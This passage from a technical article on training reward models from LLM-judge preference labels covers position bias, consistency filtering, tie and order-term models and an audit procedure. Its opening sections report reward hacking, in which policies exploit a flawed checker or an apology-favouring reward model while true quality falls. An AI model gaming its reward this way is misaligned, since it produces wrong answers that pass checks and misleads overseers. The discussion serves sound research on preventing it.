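The length example is a case of reward over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality levels off or falls. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found this pattern in both reinforcement learning and best-of-*n* selection, using a stronger reward model in place of human judgement. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar decline in DPO, which has no separate reward model. It adds that retraining the reward model on new feedback slows over-optimisation, but by less each time.

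*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports an extreme example in which researchers used GRPO to train a policy against a flawed automatic checker, with only 320 sampled answers per run. The share of answers that the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. More than half of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, so training only had to reinforce errors the policy was already making.

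Random errors alone wouldn't produce such a fall. Wen and colleagues consider a reward model whose score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. The share of any gain in score that is real is then

$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2}$$

where σ-r is the SD of true quality and σ that of the noise. If the two are equal, the reward model ranks 75% of pairs correctly and half of each point gained is real. Best-of-16 selection would improve true quality by 1.25 SD instead of 1.77. That is a substantial loss, but more optimisation still makes the answers better, never worse.

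In some of their best-of-*n* tests, true quality followed this pattern and hardly declined. In others it fell for nearly all the reward models, even though their accuracy was similar. Wen and colleagues take this drop as a sign of more complex errors. This suggests that if filtering makes scores on close pairs noisier, some of the optimisation would be wasted, but that a consistent bias on those pairs would be more dangerous.

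### Easy pairs and degenerate answers

A tilt towards easy pairs may also protect the policy. Optimisation can find answers that no sensible person would prefer, such as repeated text or an empty apology, and a reward model has to score these low. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy produced more and more of these answers until training collapsed. Almost any judge would find it easy to prefer a plain answer to an apology with no content, and training on such pairs might have prevented the failure.

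Rare failures of this kind can lower answer quality more than confusion among good answers does. Suppose 1% of a policy's answers are degenerate, and the reward model ranks them above everything else. Best-of-16 selection will then choose a degenerate answer for 15% of prompts. If each is 3 SD worse than the answer it displaces, the average loss across all prompts is 0.45 SD, nearly twice the loss from choosing at random between the top two answers. With 100 samples, the share of prompts affected rises to 63%.

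Shang and colleagues' analysis suggests that a reward model doesn't need to score such answers precisely. In their simplified setting, an answer that scores below the policy's starting average generally doesn't gain probability, no matter how inaccurate its score is. Easy pairs teach the reward model roughly what it needs for this, which is to place some answers well below the rest.

Shang and colleagues also prove that wrong scores hardly matter for answers that the starting policy is very unlikely to write. Protection against strange outputs may still be necessary, because the guarantee covers a fixed amount of training. For it to hold through longer training, the probability of those answers under the starting policy must be exponentially smaller.

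The protection is limited because a consistency filter only raises the share of easy pairs already in the pool, which may contain nothing like the degenerate answers that a later policy produces. Fresh pairs from the current policy would be more useful. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) instead adapts the reward model to the policy's latest answers during training, which led to better policies in its tests.

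### Accuracy and calibration as guides to the policy

If filtering lowers a reward model's accuracy on close pairs, the policy may not get proportionally worse. Wen and colleagues found a rank correlation between reward-model accuracy and policy performance of 0.75 under best-of-*n* and 0.61 under PPO. Their reward models differed only in how many training labels were reversed, which probably made accuracy a better predictor of policy performance than usual.

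The link is much weaker with more varied reward models. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models against each of 13 public reward models. They designed a measure of accuracy that ignores a ranking error when all the rejected answers score below the policy's average. This measure usually predicted the policy's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones.

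One reason is that accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues prove that training is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to the answers a policy is likely to write, even if it ranks them all correctly. In their experiments, the spread of scores on the policy's answers correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true quality after one pass through the data, while accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs correlated at −0.51. The negative correlation partly reflects a perfectly accurate reward model that they had deliberately given a narrow spread.

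The wider gaps that filtering produces may be an advantage here, but probably a small one. Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before measuring their spread, so doubling every gap would not have changed the result. They also found that when an imperfect reward model had a wide spread, the policy improved quickly at first, but its true quality levelled off sooner and could then fall.

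Calibration seems to predict policy quality even less well than accuracy does. In tests by Wen and colleagues, the expected calibration error (ECE) had a correlation of only 0.17 with policy performance under best-of-*n* and 0.06 under PPO. These weak correlations are not very surprising, because best-of-*n* depends only on the ranking of the scores, not their scale, and the PPO runs had no penalty (weighted by β) for moving away from the reference model that inflated rewards could have weakened.

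Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured calibration on the policy's own answers while it trained. Their judge, a converted language model with about 26 billion parameters, estimates the probability that a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. They averaged its estimates over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", and applied Platt scaling fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from other models. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, changing only the reward between runs.

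| Reward | ECE on the policy's answers | Accuracy on MATH500 after training |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 72.2% |
| Random | – | 72.8% |
| Ordinary LLM judge | 0.141 | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 0.074 | 76.8% |
| Answer key | – | 76.9% |

Halving the calibration error was associated with a gain of 1.3 points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.16). Agnihotri and Kapoor point out that in 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so a better judge could make little difference.

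The calibrated judge did less well when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the policy only on 1,758 problems it usually failed. The judge gave the policy's answers an average 0.28 probability of being correct, but only 17% of them were. The resulting policy scored 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for one trained with the answer key, though this difference was not significant either. They attribute the shortfall to the judge's overconfidence.

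The narrow gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers probably did more harm than the high average. GRPO subtracts the group's average, which cancels any amount added equally to every answer, so the high average can't be the whole explanation. The reward in this run, which also included partial credit for the steps before the first error, averaged 0.73 for correct answers and 0.41 for wrong ones, while the answer key gives 1 and 0. A consistency filter would probably make gaps too wide, so the narrow gap here is a different fault.

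More relevantly, the calibration that Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted to answers of mixed difficulty failed on a different mix of problems, where 83% of the answers were wrong. A reward model fitted to mostly easy pairs could likewise be well calibrated on its own data but unreliable on the more closely matched answers that an improving policy produces. The evidence is still thin, because it comes from one training run per reward with a small policy, and the researchers work for the company that built the judge.

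## Keeping close pairs without keeping the framing effect

Filtered data contain too few close pairs, and the labels that remain have inflated log-odds. These faults need separate repairs. The table shows how several remedies perform under the simple judge model. Its second column starts from equal numbers of pairs at margins 0, 1, 2 and 3. The last two columns show the preference a reward model would learn at margin 1, where a judge without position pull picks the better answer 73% of the time.

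| Treatment of flips | Zero-margin pairs in the data, *b* = 1 | Learned preference at margin 1, *b* = 1 | Learned preference at margin 1, *b* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 16% | 88% | 88% |
| Give each answer half a vote | 25% | 69% | 55% |
| Keep both verdicts and fit an order term | 25% | 73% | 73% |
| Discard them and reweight the rest | 25% | 88% | 88% |
| Discard them, reweight the rest and halve the log-odds | 25% | 73% | 73% |
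| Send them to new annotators | 25% | 81% | 75% |

### Ties and averages

The simplest remedy records each flip as a tie, as Zheng and colleagues did for MT-Bench. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends this rule for LLM judges. To train on the ties, a developer can set a target *t* of 1 when both verdicts name A, 0 when both name B and 0.5 for a flip, and minimise

$$-t \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1-t) \log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

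This loss equals the average of the ordinary losses on the two verdicts, so giving each verdict half a vote is the same as training on the verdicts from both orders. Every pair stays in the data, and equally good answers get equal scores.

At other margins, position pull still moves the odds closer to even, as it does in any unfiltered labels. With a margin of *m* = 1 and a pull of *b* = 1, the learned score gap is 0.80 instead of 1. With *b* = 3, a margin of 1 shrinks to 0.20 and a margin of 3 shrinks to 1.09, so a strong pull shrinks the gap proportionally more for close pairs than for easy ones.

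A model with a separate outcome for ties can avoid the flattening. Multiplying out the judge's probabilities gives the relative frequencies of the three possible results:

$$\text{both A} : \text{flip} : \text{both B} \;=\; e^{m} : 2\cosh b : e^{-m}$$

Davidson published a tie model of this form in 1970, and *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) reviews it. If *b* is the same for every pair, fitting Davidson's model with a constant tie term recovers *m* exactly. The developer has to keep the ties during the fit, because the remaining labels have log-odds of 2*m*.

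### An order term

Sports statisticians faced the same problem with home advantage. In 1977, Davidson and Beaver added a multiplier γ to the Bradley-Terry model for whichever competitor has the favoured position. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) gives a Bayesian version, and *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) documents standard software for fitting it. If each answer's strength is *e* to the power of its score and γ = *e* to the power *b*, then

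$$P(A \succ B \mid A \text{ first}) = \frac{\gamma\, e^{r_A}}{\gamma\, e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B + b)$$

This is the rule that the simple judge model already uses, so a developer can train a reward model on unfiltered verdicts as follows:

1. Enter both verdicts for each pair as separate examples, including the flips.
2. Add *b* to the score gap when the chosen answer came first, and subtract it when the chosen answer came second.
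3. Fit *b* together with the reward model.
4. Drop *b* when scoring new answers.

With *m* = 1 and *b* = 1, the judge picks the better answer 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. These rates correspond to log-odds of 2 and 0. Half their sum is the true margin, 1, and half their difference is the position pull, also 1. Averaging log-odds recovers the true margin, unlike averaging probabilities, because the pull is a constant shift only on the log-odds scale.

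The method is less accurate when the pull varies. Suppose *b* is 0 for half the pairs and 2 for the other half, and the reward model can't distinguish the two kinds. A single order term then turns a margin of 1 into 0.84, still closer than the 0.71 from half-votes. If the pull differs between essays and code, separate terms for each would help. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* criticises older models for assuming the same order effect at every level of strength. An LLM judge's pull could likewise change with the quality of the answers.

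If the judge has no randomness, the order term can place a flipped pair inside the band around zero, but the verdicts on that pair don't show where in the band it lies.

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) applied an order term to LLM judges. Its model gives each pair a preference θ and a tendency to tie, and each judge a position bias β that changes sign when the answers swap places. The log-odds of A over B are 2θ + 2β in one order and 2θ − 2β in the other, so *b* in the retention formula equals 2β. The model also estimates how each human annotator tends to mislabel.

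They estimated β for three judges on pairs of summaries from SummEval, a collection with expert and crowdworker ratings. Negative values mean a bias towards the second summary. The last two columns show the results of the retention formula for these estimates, ignoring declared ties.

| Judge | Estimated β | Implied *b* | Retention at margin 0 | Retention at margin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | −0.22 | 49% | 91% |
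| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | −1.14 | 37% | 85% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | −2.35 | −4.70 | 2% | 15% |

The raw verdicts support the ranking. Claude-Haiku-4.5's answer changed with the order on 908 pairs. On 794 of these it chose whichever summary came second both times, and on one it chose whichever came first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answer changed on 142 pairs, and it chose the second summary both times on 68 and the first on 38. Zhang, Meng and colleagues suggest that combining several judges cancels opposing position effects, but all three of these judges favor the second summary.

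Removing the order effect didn't bring the labels closer to every group's preferences. The full model predicted held-out expert labels with 65.3% accuracy, compared with 44.8% for a majority vote of the other annotators, but on crowdworkers' labels it scored 42.3%, compared with 64.7% for the majority vote. The model's uncertainty correlated with human disagreement (rank correlation 0.40). *BayesJudge* leaves open whether its probabilities make better training data.

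The paper also proves that forced choices hide ties. If a judge that must pick a winner chooses A 60% of the time, it may prefer A in 60% of cases and B in 40%, or it may be indifferent in 80%, prefer A in 12% and prefer B in 8%. No number of forced choices can distinguish these two possibilities, so a developer who wants to identify indifference has to let the judge declare a tie.

Fitting an order term may not require judging every pair in both orders. *DIAL* (2026) combines five LLM judges with some human labels and estimates a position effect for each judge. In one test, it kept all the judgements in one order but only 5% of those in the other. *DIAL* remained stable, while methods that ignored order got worse.

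### Weighting the pairs that survive

A developer who inherits a filtered data set can't bring back the flips, but can restore the original mix of margins by weighting each remaining pair by the inverse of its retention rate. With *b* = 1, a pair at margin 0 gets a weight of 2.5 and a pair at margin 3 gets 1.2.

The weights leave the odds at each margin unchanged. Pairs at margin 1 still favour the better answer 88% of the time, because weighting multiplies the right and wrong labels by the same number. To correct this as well, the loss has to include the number of agreeing frames, *k*:

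$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{R(m)} \left[-\log \sigma\big(k\,(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})\big)\right]$$

For a both-orders filter, *k* is 2, so the fitted gap is half the log-odds of the kept labels. Dividing the reward model's scores by *k* after training has the same effect if the model is flexible and unregularised. The log-odds double exactly only if the two verdicts are independent, so it is safer to estimate the divisor from a sample of unfiltered pairs.

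The developer also needs to estimate the retention rates, and could do this by running the same judge on similar raw pairs and measuring how retention changes with an outside margin. But Deng and colleagues found that reward models often disagree about margins, so a pair that one model scores as close may get the wrong weight.

Weighting fails completely where retention is zero, which happens inside the band when the judge has no randomness. Very low retention is nearly as bad. At Claude-Haiku-4.5's estimated pull, each surviving pair at margin 0 would have to represent 56 original pairs. Even with *b* = 3, the four-margin mix shrinks from 4,000 pairs to 995, and because their weights are uneven, those 995 provide only as much statistical information as about 660 equally weighted pairs.

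### Using the judge's probabilities

An LLM judge computes a probability for each possible verdict before it writes one. Suppose it gives the full-page sleep answer a 90% probability when that answer comes second and 45% when it comes first. The written verdict changes with the order, so a filter would discard the pair and a tie rule would record 50%. Averaging the two probabilities gives 67.5%, and averaging their log-odds gives 73%.

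Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested how much information the written verdict loses. The mean of the judge's distribution was more accurate than its most likely verdict in 92 of 120 comparisons. They also tested two ways of combining the orders, with Llama-3.1-8B reasoning before it judged. Accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7% when they picked a verdict in each order and then combined the verdicts, and 73.1% when they combined the probabilities before picking a verdict. The two procedures give the same result when the orders agree, so the whole gain came from pairs on which the orders disagreed.

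However, picking a winner made the errors more confident. The mean squared error, which penalises confident mistakes, rose from 0.240 to 0.265. Keeping the combined probability as a number gave a lower error of 0.222, which favours using that probability as the target *t* in training data.

The gain was much smaller for GPT-4o, a stronger judge, whose accuracy on RewardBench rose from 89.7% to 90.5% without written reasoning and from 88.4% to 88.6% with it. Reasoning leaves little variation to average over, because the answer is usually fixed before the judge gives its verdict. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's verdicts was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured agreement with benchmark labels and did not train a policy on the results.

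### Prompts and judges that flip less

Changing the judge can prevent many flips. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared three small judges on 1,120 pairs of answers. Swapping the two answers produced inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of pairs for Llama3-8B, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite.

A better prompt can help too. *Judging the Judges*, a second paper by Soumik (2026), compared nine ways of reducing bias across five judges. One was the swap rule, with flipped verdicts counted as ties. Another combined that rule with a longer prompt that asked the judge to score five criteria and reason step by step. On 400 MT-Bench pairs, the longer prompt cut Claude Sonnet 4's ties from 32.8% to 12.5% and raised its agreement with people from 58.8% to 69.5%.

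The table shows, in percentage points, how the swap rule and the longer prompt changed agreement with the reference labels compared with a single verdict from a minimal prompt. LLMBar contains pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially attractive.

| Judge | MT-Bench, swap rule | MT-Bench, longer prompt | LLMBar, swap rule | LLMBar, longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
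| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.7 | −0.5 | −7.5 | −7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.8 | +11.5 | −4.0 | +4.0 |
| GPT-4o | +1.5 | +0.7 | −11.1 | −8.1 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +3.0 | +4.5 | −6.5 | −13.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.7 | +7.5 | −1.5 | +1.0 |

The losses on LLMBar come partly from the scoring. Every pair there has a winner, and a tie counts as wrong, so turning a flip into a tie can only lower the score. The result still matters for training, because a tie is the wrong label for a pair with a clear winner. Using the judge's probabilities would at least give more weight to the stronger of the two conflicting verdicts.

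Developers can also train judges to be consistent. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* randomises the order of the answers during the judge's training. Reversing the order of the test pairs left the resulting judge stable but changed a rival's score on one benchmark by 11.9 points. *FairJudge* (2026) makes consistency an explicit training objective, along with removing other biases.

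Fewer flips don't guarantee better labels. In Soumik's tests with two identical answers, position bias was at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 means always choosing the first. Bias towards answers formatted with headings and lists was 0.40 to 0.76 for four of the five judges. On a sample of 30 pairs with the same content, those four chose the formatted answer 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. Training a judge only for consistency could make such a bias more uniform.

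### More annotators for the flips

Having people judge the flips would focus human effort where the judge is least reliable. In the music data, about 15,000 musicality labels failed the filter, so five votes on each would take about 74,000 judgements. A random sample of the flips would need fewer judgements and still show whether they lean one way.

The developer should record the share of votes for each option. If people are evenly divided on a pair, five independent votes still split 4–1 or 5–0 in 37.5% of cases, and a majority label would hide the division entirely.

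Relabelling the flips doesn't correct the labels that passed the filter. With *m* = 1 and *b* = 1, half the pairs survive, and 88% of their labels favour the better answer. If new annotators favour it on 73% of the flips, the combined figure is 81%. The original verdicts on each flip were one vote for each answer, and the new labels replace those ties with a lead for the better answer. The developer can avoid this inflation by sending the annotators a random sample of all pairs, including those on which the judge was consistent.

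### Starting from close candidates

A developer can also offset the tilt by collecting extra close pairs before filtering. With *b* = 1, the pool would need 2.2 times as many pairs at margin 0 as at margin 3 for the two groups to be the same size after filtering. The filter would still double the log-odds of the kept labels.

Xue, Liu and Hu (2026) took a similar approach to ranking products for online shoppers in *ZOOWORK-SHOPRANKER*. They built a benchmark from adjacent products in an existing search engine's results, reasoning that the engine treats neighbours as almost equally good. Three LLM judges compared each pair in both orders. A judge counted as abstaining if it declared a tie or changed its choice when the order was reversed. The benchmark kept a pair if at least one judge chose consistently and no other judge contradicted it.

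Of 23,000 pairs, 10,511 survived (45.7%). All three judges abstained on 12,350, and consistent judges contradicted each other on only 139. The survivors fall into three groups:

| Judges that made the same consistent choice | Pairs | Share of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1,843 | 18% |
| Two | 4,445 | 42% |
| One | 4,223 | 40% |

Allowing abstentions keeps many pairs that a unanimous rule would delete, and publishing the pairs grouped by number of consistent judges lets users choose their own threshold. Every ranking model that Xue, Liu and Hu tested was 20 to 26 points less accurate on pairs with one consistent judge than on pairs with three. Some of that gap may reflect poor labels rather than difficulty, because the labels in the one-judge group mostly come from the same judge, Gemma-4-31B.

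Neighbouring products are not always close for the judges. In one search for a bohemian jumpsuit under $100, the pair was a $44 jumpsuit and a $239 one. This was an easy pair because the judges checked stated requirements such as price first. Choosing neighbours makes close pairs more common in the pool, but the filter still favours the easier comparisons among them.

The training data followed a stricter rule that required two judges to agree in both orders. After a first round of training, Xue, Liu and Hu sent the judges pairs that their own model scored almost equally. Accuracy on easy development pairs rose slightly, from 83.6% to 84.4%, and then stalled. The share of new pairs with clean, agreed labels fell from 26% to 6%, because the judges increasingly saw two good products or two bad ones. The released models don't use these extra pairs. Searching harder for close pairs therefore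 yields few usable labels if the developer still requires agreement. A method that accepts ties could have used the other 94% as evidence that the paired products were nearly equal.

### An audit for filtered data

A developer can check a filter with a few thousand pairs set aside at random before filtering:

1. **Retention by margin.** Obtain each pair's margin from human ratings or from a reward model unrelated to the judge. Sort the pairs into four groups by margin and compare the share that passes in each. With 500 pairs in a group, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, enough to detect most of the differences that Brocai and Becker found. Repeating some prompts in the same order shows how many flips are due to noise.
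2. **An unfiltered test set.** Keep the flips in the test data, collect several human votes on each pair, and report the reward model's accuracy separately for each group. On pairs that divide people evenly, compare the predicted probability with 50% instead of counting correct answers.
3. **Calibration by margin.** In each group, find the multiplier for the reward model's score gaps that best predicts the judge's unfiltered verdicts, with an order term to absorb position pull. A multiplier near 0.5 in every group is the sign of doubled log-odds, and halving all the scores corrects it. If the multiplier differs between groups, no single rescaling will work. Repeating the fit with the human votes shows whether the reward model is also overconfident about people's preferences.
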